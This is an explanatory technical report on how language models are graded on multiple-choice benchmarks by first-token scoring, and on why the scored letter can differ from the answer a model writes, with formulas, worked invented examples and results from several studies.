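# First-token scoring of multiple-choice questions and the answers language models write

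## How a multiple-choice question becomes a score

First-token scoring is a way of grading language models on multiple-choice questions. An evaluator gives the model a question with lettered options, reads the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next piece of text, and records the most probable letter as the answer, without the model writing anything. Researchers have used this method since about 2020, first on tests of school and professional knowledge and later on opinion surveys too.

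People who use a chatbot read its reply, which may open with "Sure", explain before settling on an option, or decline to answer. The letter the evaluator records can then differ from the answer a reader would take from the reply. Whether it does depends on how the model generates text and which part of that process the evaluator looks at.

### Tokens, probabilities and replies

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the model. The full list of its tokens is its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. Given some text (the prompt), the model performs one computation, called a forward pass, that produces a number for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which gives how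 likely each token is to come next in the text.

To write a reply, a program selects one token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it selects a token that marks the end. In greedy decoding, the program always selects the most probable token. In sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt may differ from the first word on.

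The probability of a whole passage follows from the chain rule. For a prompt $x$ and a passage $y$ of $m$ tokens,

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Each factor is at most one, so long passages tend to be less probable than short ones, whatever their content. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the factors, which avoids extremely small numbers and doesn't change the ranking.

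A base model is a model trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests and hold conversations. Familiar chatbots are instruction-tuned, but first-token scoring developed alongside base models, and much of its logic makes sense only with them in mind.

### Three ways to read one prompt

Here is a complete prompt of the usual kind:

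```
Question: Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Argon
Answer:
```

The layout is the standard lettered one in *Prompt Formats*, by the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. That document is part of the manual for the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks. The text ends after "Answer:" so that a letter naturally comes next. Evaluators often put a few solved questions first, in the same layout, with the correct letters filled in. This is called few-shot prompting, or "5-shot" when there are five solved questions.

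Instruction-tuned models are trained on conversations with special markers for who is speaking, and a chat template adds those markers to the prompt. One marker before the question opens the user's turn, and another after "Answer:" opens the assistant's turn. A general instruction to the assistant may come before all of this. As EleutherAI's *Chat Templates* explains, solved examples can then become earlier turns of the same conversation. The scored position, where the evaluator reads the next-token distribution, is now at the start of the assistant's turn instead of directly after "Answer:", so the model is beginning a reply rather than completing a line in a quiz as a base model does.

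Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, distinguish three ways of getting a choice out of such a prompt, which they call label-based, sequence-based and generation-based prediction. First-token scoring is the label-based one. It takes the option label with the highest probability at the scored position:

$$\hat{y}=\underset{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\;P(\ell\mid x).$$

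Sequence scoring ranks the options by the probability of their full text, which the chain rule supplies. Because the raw product favours short options, evaluators usually normalise for length, most simply by averaging the log-probability over the $n$ tokens of an option $a$:

$$\hat{a}=\underset{a}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i\mid x,\,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}).$$

Taking the $n$th root of the product gives the same ranking. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge to their training data, still uses this form to measure a model's preference for an answer. The invented numbers below could all come from one model given the prompt about the atmosphere. They assume that "Carbon dioxide" takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.02 and 0.9, and that every other option takes one.

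| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text | Text, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Oxygen | 0.14 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| B. Nitrogen | 0.52 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| C. Carbon dioxide | 0.06 | 0.018 | 0.134 |
| D. Argon | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With the same model, first-token scoring correctly picks B, nitrogen, and so does sequence scoring on the raw probabilities. Sequence scoring with length normalisation picks carbon dioxide, because "dioxide" is nearly certain after "Carbon", which raises that answer's average per token.

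The probabilities of the four letters add up to 0.75, a sum called the option mass. Some evaluators rescale the four values to sum to one, which turns B's 0.52 into 0.69. This renormalisation cannot change which letter ranks first, but it hides the 0.25 of probability that was on other tokens.

The last method is generation with answer extraction. The model writes a reply, which might be "B" or a sentence about nitrogen, and a program or a second model classifies it as one of the options, a refusal or neither. One of EleutherAI's built-in formats makes this easier by asking the model to end with a fixed phrase followed by the letter. Extraction introduces its own errors, because a pattern that fits one model's style may miss another's.

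In the invented example, greedy decoding would start the reply with "B", because 0.52 is the highest value in the vocabulary. First-token scoring only requires the correct letter to rank first among the four, even if another token is more probable. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives a biology question where this happens: the correct letter beats the other three, but the most probable token overall is "Zygote". The model gets a point if the letters are compared, but none if a program searches the generated text for a letter, because it finds "Zygote" instead.

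### Why evaluators settled on letters

The practice began with scoring the text of each option. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it using only prompts, without training it on the individual tasks. On multiple-choice tasks they ranked the options by sequence scoring. According to EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization*, Brown and colleagues averaged over tokens in most cases, but on three sets of exam questions (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE) they divided an option's probability by the probability the model gives the same words without the question. The only reason they gave for treating these three differently was that it improved the results.

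Averaging over tokens makes the score depend on the model's tokenizer, so two models that give every string the same probability can still score differently. EleutherAI's harness divides by the number of bytes for that reason. *LLaMA* (2023), the report on Meta's first model of that name, divides by the number of characters, except on two datasets, where it uses GPT-3's correction. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, compares four schemes on 15 models, dataset by dataset, to decide which to prescribe. The need for this comparison suggests that no formula is obviously right.

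Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, explained much of the trouble. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including all the ways of wording one idea. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model that can answer the question will put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option. The correct option, "whirlpool bath", gets only part of the rest, and because the phrase is rare, that can be less than "puddle" gets. Similarly, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher score than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but "Canada" scored higher when the other option was worded "U.S. of A.". The probability of an option's text therefore depends on both how good the answer is and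 how common its wording is.

To fix this, they refined GPT-3's correction, dividing an option's probability after the full question by its probability after a short stub such as "the answer is:", so that rare wordings no longer counted against it. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% with raw probabilities, 43.8% with length normalisation and 58.0% with this correction. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a passage, the model scored 53.5% with the correction and 77.2% with length normalisation. With the same model and questions, changing the scoring formula could raise or lower the result by more than 20 points.

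The problem persists in newer models. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained an English and a Spanish model on the same material, with one corpus translated from the other, and found the English model 5.3 points ahead on easy science questions under raw sequence scoring. Normalising by characters widened the gap to 5.9 points, and normalising by tokens widened it to 8.0. Dividing out the unconditional probability narrowed it only to 4.4. When the two models generated their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. Rewording only the correct option, using the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability, raised accuracy by about 8 points for a model of one billion parameters and about 14 for models of three and eight billion. Some of that rise is automatic, because only the correct option could be replaced with a more probable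 wording. But rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by a similar amount, and the sensitivity persisted in open models of 70 and 120 billion parameters. Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, also found that superficial features of the options affect both raw and length-normalised scores.

Letters avoid most of this. MMLU, the benchmark that did most to spread them, came out in the same year as GPT-3. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues assembled four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and their code labelled the options with letters and compared only the probabilities of those four letters. Lettered prompts were still uncommon two years later, when Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, could name only two reports on new language models that had used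 them, those on DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and only for a few datasets.

Robinson and colleagues argued for scoring letters in general, rather than the text of the options. A letter's probability doesn't directly reflect how grammatical or common the option's wording is. Each letter is a single token, so its score needs no normalising for length. The model also reads all the options before assigning probabilities, so it can compare them. A question with $n$ options takes one forward pass instead of $n$, or instead of $2n$ with the unconditional correction. On 20 datasets, with OpenAI's code model Codex, lettered prompts beat sequence scoring on all but four, by 9.7 points on average and by 44 at most.

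There was a catch, which Robinson and colleagues called symbol binding. To gain from letters a model must connect each letter with the option printed beside it, and many models of the time could not. GPT-3, asked a question whose options were pizza, a lollipop and French beans, gave "A" the highest probability when A was pizza, and still did when A was French beans. To measure the ability they put each question to a model with its options in every possible order, and computed the share of orderings that led to its most frequent answer. On 100 OpenBookQA questions GPT-2 and a smaller instruction-tuned model came out near 25%, the floor for four options. Codex and the large instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 came out far higher. The accuracies on that dataset follow the same line:

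| Model | Best result with sequence scoring | Lettered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

A low score on letters can therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or that it knows the answer but cannot match it to a letter. For example, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model from 2022, scored 72.4% on easy science questions when they ranked the option texts, but 26.5%, about what guessing would score, when they ranked the letters.

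In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed that printing the options in the prompt also shifts probability onto the listed answers and away from their synonyms. They derived a test for whether synonyms could still affect the result. If the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, synonyms cannot change which option wins. In the atmosphere example, 0.25 lies outside the four letters and B leads A by 0.38, so B would still win. With instruction-tuned models and two solved examples in the prompt, competing wordings could have changed at most 5% of predictions on any of their three datasets. But showing the options lowered accuracy for some base models, including Meta's OPT 30B.

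Base models gave researchers another reason to read probabilities, whether of letters or of texts. A base model may respond to a question with another question, which a program can't easily score, whereas ranking a fixed list always returns a valid option. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) accept this reason for older models, whose free text was often uninterpretable, but argue that it no longer applies to instruction-tuned models that can state a choice. Biderman and colleagues still see a use for the method with small models and base models, which may rank options sensibly long before they can write a good answer.

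### One benchmark, several scores

By 2023 MMLU results appeared in the announcement of almost every new model, and readers compared them as if they measured the same thing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, and its users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there than in Meta's own report. Hugging Face traced the difference to the code. Three programs in common use turned the same questions into scores in three ways. The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the letters. HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, had the model generate an answer and checked it against the right letter. EleutherAI's harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. All three put five solved examples in the prompt. A selection from the eight models tested:

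| Model | Letters compared (original code) | Letter generated (HELM) | Full answers compared (harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower with the harness than with the original code, and lost first place to Falcon-40B. GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher with the harness, as a model with poor symbol binding would. The wording of the prompts also differed slightly between the programs, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. Biderman and colleagues later used the same prompt throughout, without solved examples, and changed only the strings they scored. Mistral-7B rose from 48.3% when they scored option texts to 58.6% when they scored letters, while Falcon-7B fell from 29.1% to 25.4%.

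The two columns that rely on letters, one comparing the letters' probabilities and the other checking a generated letter, differ by at most 2.4 points for each of the eight models. First-token scoring was therefore a nearly harmless shortcut for generation with these models. But all eight were base models, and each prompt included five examples in which a bare letter followed "Answer:". The comparison doesn't guarantee the same agreement without those examples or with a model trained to converse.

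The harness's developers changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began recomputing its ranking. The best-known benchmark and the best-known public ranking of open models now both used first-token scoring.

### What the frameworks do in 2026

HELM moved further towards generated text because companies that sell access to their models through an interface often withhold token probabilities, which outsiders need to compute a first-token score. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, gave this reason for grading only the generated letter on their new MMLU leaderboard. An older HELM method had used token probabilities. Under the new method, Anthropic's Claude 3, an instruction-tuned model, replied to the 5-shot prompt in complete sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add the line "Answer with only a single letter."

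EleutherAI's harness, updated to version 0.4.12 in May 2026 (EleutherAI, *lm-eval 0.4.12*, 2026), still scores multiple-choice tasks by comparing the log-probabilities of the options (EleutherAI, *Concepts & Architecture*). In the standard lettered format, those options are the letters. The harness generates answers only if the user asks for it, and it applies a chat template only if told to (EleutherAI, *Entry Points*). With the default settings, an instruction-tuned model on a lettered benchmark therefore gets first-token scoring on a bare quiz prompt, a form of text that few of its users will ever send it.

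Inspect, the framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead has the model generate a reply to a multiple-choice question, and a matching scorer extracts the choice from the text. Its documentation uses this method even for HellaSwag, the classic example of a benchmark scored by ranking option texts by probability.

A single study can use both conventions. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics questions with three options each, ran models with public weights through the harness and ranked the options by length-normalised log-probability. It used generated text for closed models because their probabilities were unavailable. A gap between an open and a closed model on that benchmark may therefore reflect differences in scoring as well as in mathematical ability.

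## Why the top-ranked letter can differ from the written answer

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) opens with a question on which first-token scoring gives C but the model's written reply chooses A. The scoring program correctly ranked the letters by probability, but a reply can begin with thousands of other tokens, and instruction-tuned models often give one of those a higher probability than any of the letters. Even when told to give only a single letter, some models in the study began with "Sure!" or "Based on the information provided in the question" and named their option afterwards.

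### One question, step by step

In this invented example, a model receives a question with four options and assigns the following probabilities to the first token of its reply. The last column gives the answers it reaches across many sampled replies.

| First token | Probability | Where the reply ends |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | A in 80% of replies, C in 20% |
| I | 0.20 | refusal in 90%, A in 10% |
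| C | 0.04 | C |
| A | 0.03 | A |
| B | 0.02 | B |
| D | 0.01 | D |

The last four rows assume that a letter written first stands as the answer.

First-token scoring uses only those four rows and picks C, which leads A by 0.01. Dividing each letter's probability by the option mass, 0.10, turns C's 0.04 into 0.40, so the model appears to favour C with some uncertainty.

A user reads the whole reply, so the probability of each answer must be summed over the possible openings. This gives 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.61 for A and 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.18 for C.

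| Answer | Renormalised score | Share of sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Refusal | none | 0.18 |

Both columns describe the same model correctly. The renormalised score is each letter's probability given that the reply starts with an answer letter, but nine in ten replies don't.

Some replies neither choose a single option nor refuse to answer. Wang and colleagues found some that named two options, joined by "or", and one that discussed the question at length without choosing anything. A full account of text answers therefore needs a category for such replies as well as one for refusals.

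### Why openers take so much of the probability

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found that the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the most probable first token a probability of 0.65 on average on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The twentieth most probable token got 0.000013. In replies to maths problems, the first token was typically a word such as "First", "Let" or "To", which does not commit the model to a particular answer.

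Tuning seems to strengthen the preference. Kim and No compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma4-31B and found that the tuned version put nearly all its probability on a single first token, while the base model spread it more widely. They also found that the preferred first token's probability rose during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That kind of training gives every token in a successful reply the same credit, including the first, and the preferred first token appears in most of the successful replies simply because the model uses it most.

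A first token's probability was also a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the reply. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was forced to start with its twentieth most probable token, it still solved 85.4% of the problems, against 87.7% with its most probable one. None of these prompts asked for a letter, so the figures don't carry over to multiple-choice questions. But they make it plausible that a low probability for "C" at the start of a reply mostly reflects how the model tends to begin replies, and has little to do with how it evaluates option C.

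### What renormalisation hides

Renormalisation can produce a full set of scores even when the permitted answers have almost no probability. *Scoring the Wrong Question*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), contains an extreme case in which those answers together had about five trillionths of the total probability.

This matters most when researchers treat the score as a measure of confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of model reliability across prompt variants, defines two such measures, the raw probability of the chosen letter and its renormalised value. For the invented question, these are 0.04 and 0.40. The audit uses the renormalised value for its main figures on calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy. It also warns that neither measures the probability of the answer a model reaches after reasoning in its reply.

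Commercial interfaces often return probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens, which may not include every option letter. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which puts value-survey questions to models, keeps the option letters among the 20 and ignores the other tokens. If some letters are missing, it divides the probability left over outside the 20 equally among them, capping each share at the probability of the least probable letter that did appear. It then renormalises. If no letter has a usable probability, it records a uniform distribution over the options. A model that almost always starts with an opener could therefore be recorded as having no preference among the answers.

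Some studies use the probabilities of all the options instead of only the top letter. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 open models rate symptoms from interviews. The study read each rating in two ways, one of which was the expected value, the average of the options' scores weighted by their probabilities. If A to D stood for scores of 0 to 3 in the invented example, the renormalised probabilities would give an expected value of 1.3, while the sampled replies that choose an option would average 0.5.

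### A general relation

The example follows from a short formula. None of the cited works gives the derivation below in this form. It still assumes that a letter written first is the final answer, and it applies to replies sampled directly from the model's probabilities.

Let $p(\ell)$ be the probability of option letter $\ell$ at the scored position, and let $m$ be the option mass. The renormalised scores are $q(\ell)=p(\ell)/m$, with $q=0$ for a refusal and for "neither". Let $r(a)$ be the probability that a reply ends in answer $a$, given that it begins with something other than an option letter. A reply begins with a letter with probability $m$ and with something else with probability $1-m$, so the distribution of text answers $t$ is a mixture:

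$$t(a)=m\,q(a)+(1-m)\,r(a).$$

Subtracting $q(a)$ from both sides gives $t(a)-q(a)=(1-m)\,(r(a)-q(a))$. Total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Here

$$\mathrm{TV}(t,q)=(1-m)\,\mathrm{TV}(r,q).$$

In the example, replies that begin with "Sure" or "I" end in A with probability 0.644, in C with 0.156 and in a refusal with 0.2. The distance between $r$ and $q$ is 0.544, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 0.49, so nearly half of the probability would have to move to turn the scores into the distribution of responses users see.

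The distance is small if the option mass is close to one, or if the replies that start with an opener favour the same options as the letters do. Low option mass can therefore signal a wrong score but doesn't prove that the score is wrong. Guo and colleagues found a case where two permitted answers, "True" and "False", had almost none of the probability, yet their renormalised values still ranked a model's correct answers above its wrong ones far better than chance.

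There is also a condition under which the top-ranked letter must be the most likely text answer. Call the top letter $a$ and the runner-up $b$. Replies that start with $a$ already give it a probability of at least $p(a)$. Any other option can reach at most $p(b)+(1-m)$, which happens if every reply with a different opening ends there, and a refusal can reach at most $1-m$. The top letter therefore wins whenever

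$$p(a)-p(b)>1-m.$$

Wiegreffe and colleagues use the same inequality in their test for synonyms. They also introduced $m$, which they call "probability mass on answer choices". The question about the atmosphere satisfies the inequality, so nitrogen would also be the most common written answer. The invented question does not, because the lead is 0.01 and a probability of 0.90 lies outside the answer choices.

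The lead can never exceed $m$, so the condition can only hold if more than half of the probability is on the letters. Guo and colleagues use the same value, 0.5, as a practical minimum, and treat a median below it as a sign that the scoring has failed. Their definition of option mass also covers options longer than one token, by adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens and counting any shared token once. When options share a first token, the sum can be high even though that token doesn't distinguish them.

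High option mass doesn't make the answer right, either. It only means that the model is about to write one of the permitted symbols.

### Sampled replies and greedy replies

The inequality concerns the most common answer over many replies. A single sampled reply can differ from the top-ranked letter even if the model always starts with a letter. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, worked out the size of this effect for tests of misgendering, which means referring to a person with the wrong pronouns. One kind of test puts each candidate pronoun into a blank in a fixed sentence and picks the one that makes the sentence most probable. The other kind lets the model continue a text and takes the first pronoun it writes. If the first token written is a pronoun, and the program samples from the model's plain probabilities, the chance that the two tests pick different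 pronouns is at least

$$\delta^{*}=1-\frac{\max_{p}P(p\mid x)}{\sum_{p}P(p\mid x)},$$

where $p$ runs over the candidate pronouns and $x$ is the text before the blank. The fraction is the renormalised score of the most probable pronoun. Applied to the invented question, with letters in place of pronouns, the minimum is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. That is the disagreement sampling alone would cause if every reply began with a letter. With the openers included, a sampled reply differs from C with probability 0.82.

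Disagreement is at its minimum if the pronoun that makes the full sentence most probable is also the most probable next word. The two pronouns can differ because the sentence's probability also depends on the words after the blank, and disagreement is then higher. The model may also be very unlikely to write those later words.

Across six models from three families, Subramonian and colleagues found that the two kinds of test disagreed on 20.2% of instances. Their experiments restricted sampling to the more probable tokens and allowed the pronoun to come later in the text, so the formula helps to explain this figure but doesn't predict it. The correlation between the two tests was mostly close to zero on MISGENDERED, which uses ready-made sentences, but ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 on TANGO, where the researchers built the sentences from text that the models had generated. This fits the idea that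 probabilities agree better with behaviour when the scored text is something the model would write anyway. Two of the researchers also read 2,400 generated texts and found that models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or occupation, which the automatic test counted as correct.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness, which changes the condition under which the top-ranked letter and the written answer agree. For the invented question, the reply now starts with "Sure" every time, and its final answer depends on the most probable next token at each later step. That answer is probably A, but the percentages in the table aren't enough to determine it. If the replies ending in A use many different wordings and those ending in C all use the same one, greedy decoding may produce the reply ending in C.

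If a letter is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, the greedy reply begins with it and, by the earlier assumption, the two answers agree. This can happen even when the option mass is low, since a letter with a probability of 0.04 is enough if every other token has less. Conversely, four letters with probabilities of 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 have an option mass of 60%, but the greedy reply begins with "Sure" if that token has 0.40. An evaluator should therefore check the top token for greedy replies and the option mass for sampled ones. In practice the two checks mostly agree. Guo and colleagues compared them on 1,024 readings, and on 13 of these one check passed and the other failed.

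In an appendix, *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark that asks models for the moral of a fable, compares the top-ranked letter with the first token sampled from the model, using 100 questions and three runs. It states that the comparison matters only with random sampling, because otherwise the two are identical. That is true only if the most probable token is a letter, a condition the appendix omits. For GPT-4o, the paper reports that the letters were consistently among the 20 most probable tokens, which is a much weaker condition. The twentieth token can be extremely improbable, as the measurements by Kim and No show.

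A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Lowering the temperature below 1 moves plain sampling towards greedy decoding, and raising it flattens the distribution. In the invented example, the letters' share of first tokens is 0.10 at a temperature of 1, about 0.006 at 0.5 and 0.32 at 2. The model ranks the same letter first at all three temperatures, but the share of replies that start with a letter changes more than fiftyfold. Wang and colleagues observed that mismatches became rarer as they raised the temperature, while the answers became less consistent. Mismatches may have become rarer partly because more replies started with a letter, though temperature also affects every later token.

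### When the first letter is only a word

A reply can begin with an option letter that isn't its answer, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two failures of first-token scoring in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. In first-token misalignment, the most probable token is not an option label, as with "Sure". In first-token misinterpretation, it is a label, but the model is using it as an ordinary word. In their example, the reply begins "A possible answer could be C", and first-token scoring records A.

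An evaluator can detect misalignment from the next-token distribution by looking up the top token or computing the option mass. To detect misinterpretation, the evaluator has to read the continuation, because the article "A" and the label "A" can be the same token, whose probability then covers both uses. The option mass may therefore be close to one even when most replies go on to choose something else. Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct opened some replies with phrases such as "A clever question!", and they had to avoid counting that "A" as an answer.

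The formula can take this in. Let $s$ be the distribution of text answers among the replies that start with a letter. Then $t=m\,s+(1-m)\,r$, and the distance between text answers and scores obeys

$$\mathrm{TV}(t,q)\le m\,\mathrm{TV}(s,q)+(1-m)\,\mathrm{TV}(r,q).$$

The first term comes from replies that open with a letter that isn't their final answer, and the second from replies that open with something else. Raising the option mass shrinks the second term but gives the first more weight.

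With four options, "A" is the only label that is also a common English word. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has up to ten options, labelled A to J, which adds "I", the first word of many refusals and hedged answers. If the invented question had ten options, the 0.20 on "I" would rank the ninth option clearly first, although nine in ten of the replies that begin with "I" are refusals.

Programs that extract answers from generated text can make the same mistake. The rule in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* first checks whether the first character of the reply is a valid label, and searches further only if it isn't. Applied literally, it would count "A possible answer could be C" as A and, on a ten-option question, "I believe the answer is C" as I. It would also count "Based on the information" as B, because it checks the first character rather than the first word.

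### Not answering and answering wrongly

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, draw a related distinction, between a model that fails to enter "answer mode" and one that enters it and then chooses wrongly. They call the first a gating error and the second a binding error, and measure each with a margin. Let $z(x)$ be the number that the model computes for token $x$ before softmax, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of permitted answers, $\mathcal{V}$ the vocabulary and $v^{*}$ the correct answer:

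$$\text{GateGap}=\max_{v\in\mathcal{C}}z(v)-\max_{x\in\mathcal{V}\setminus\mathcal{C}}z(x),$$

$$\text{ValueGap}=z(v^{*})-\max_{v\in\mathcal{C},\,v\neq v^{*}}z(v).$$

If the gate margin is negative, the greedy next token is not a permitted answer. If the value margin is negative, a wrong answer ranks above the right one. Differences in $z$ equal differences in log-probability, so each margin is the log of a ratio of probabilities. For the invented question, the gate margin is ln(0.04/0.70), or about −2.9. If A is the correct answer, the value margin is ln(0.03/0.04), or about −0.3. First-token scoring ignores the gate margin and marks the model wrong because the value margin is negative, although 61% of the model's sampled replies give the right answer.

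A negative gate margin corresponds to misalignment, where the most likely first token is not one of the permitted option letters. The gate does not catch misinterpretation, where the first token matches an option letter but does not select that option. For example, a reply that begins with the article "A" passes the gate.

Karim and colleagues tested small open models on artificial prompts. A prompt might state that KEY1 is "apple", continue with hundreds of tokens of filler and a competing entry, and end with "KEY1 = [", so that the next token should be "apple". The permitted answers were about 50 single-token words. Ranking only those words amounts to first-token scoring, while taking the top token of the whole vocabulary corresponds to greedy decoding. With 256 tokens of filler, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B got 36.0% correct under first-token scoring and 27.6% under greedy decoding.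 On that task, 40% of the greedy errors were failures to give any permitted answer. This share ranged from 0% to 46% across the eight listed combinations of model and task, so most errors in each were binding errors, in which the model gave a permitted but wrong word.

Ranking only the permitted words can never lower accuracy, because a right answer that is the top token overall is also the top permitted answer. Yet the reported accuracy is lower under this ranking for two of the eight combinations, by up to 1.6 points, so small differences in these results deserve little weight. The prompts also end inside an open bracket, which makes a permitted word much more likely than the start of a chat reply does, so the share of gating errors here is a poor guide to the share in conversations.

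Restating the correct entry every 128 tokens largely fixed one kind of error but not the other. On prompts with 1,024 tokens of filler, the base version of Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. A Llama model on a harder task, with 2,048 tokens, only went from 0% to 0.3%. It had stopped producing permitted answers, and restating the correct one did not make it start again.

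## How often the two answers disagree, and what stricter instructions change

Wang and colleagues counted how often the scored letter differs from the written answer in six chat models from 2023. Three were Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The other three were two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model and its larger Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the two answers differ, ranged from under 10% to over 60%, depending on the model, the questions and the instruction.

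### Six chat models from 2023

Wang and colleagues used MMLU, whose questions have right answers, and 414 questions about views on public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. They gave each model every opinion question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, so each model answered 4,140 opinion prompts under each instruction.

Each prompt produced two answers. The first was the option letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply, counting the letter of the "Refused" option where there was one. For the second, the model wrote a full reply with greedy decoding, and a trained classifier (99% accurate on the opinion questions) labeled the reply as one of the options or a refusal. Because both answers came from the same prompt and greedy decoding has no sampling noise, every mismatch not caused by a classifier error comes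 from first-token misalignment or misinterpretation.

On OpinionQA, the mismatch rate of the Llama 2 models fell with size, from 66.2% for the 7B model to 13.3% for the 70B. Two answers picked independently at random from four options would differ on 75% of questions, so the smallest model's scored letter predicted its reply only slightly better than a random letter would. Refusals caused some of the mismatches, but a considerable share had other causes. The Mistral models generally had lower mismatch rates.

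On MMLU, Wang and colleagues told the models to give only a single letter, and put no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
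| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The accuracy gaps are much smaller than the mismatch rates, and a little bookkeeping explains why. Let $u$ be the share of questions on which the text is right and the letter wrong, $v$ the share with the reverse, and $w$ the share on which both are wrong but differ. Then

$$\text{mismatch rate}=u+v+w,\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{text}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{first}}=u-v.$$

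The accuracy gap cannot exceed the mismatch rate, but it can be zero even when the mismatch rate is high. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the errors made by only one method nearly cancelled out, leaving a gap of 0.8 points. An evaluator who compared only the accuracies might conclude that the methods agree, although they gave different answers to about one question in seven.

All six models scored lower when graded by first token than by their text answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that first-token scoring underrates instruction-tuned models, and more so when the mismatch rate is higher. The trend is loose, since the 7B model had a higher mismatch rate than the 13B model but lost fewer points (6.1 against 7.4). The 7B model's text score would probably have been higher if it had not refused every question in one of MMLU's 57 subjects.

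The six models rank in the same order under both methods, but the gaps between them differ. Mistral 7B v0.1 leads Llama 2 13B by 4.4 points on written answers and by 11.0 points on first tokens.

All these rates are for greedy decoding. Mismatches fell at higher temperatures, perhaps partly because refusals also became less frequent.

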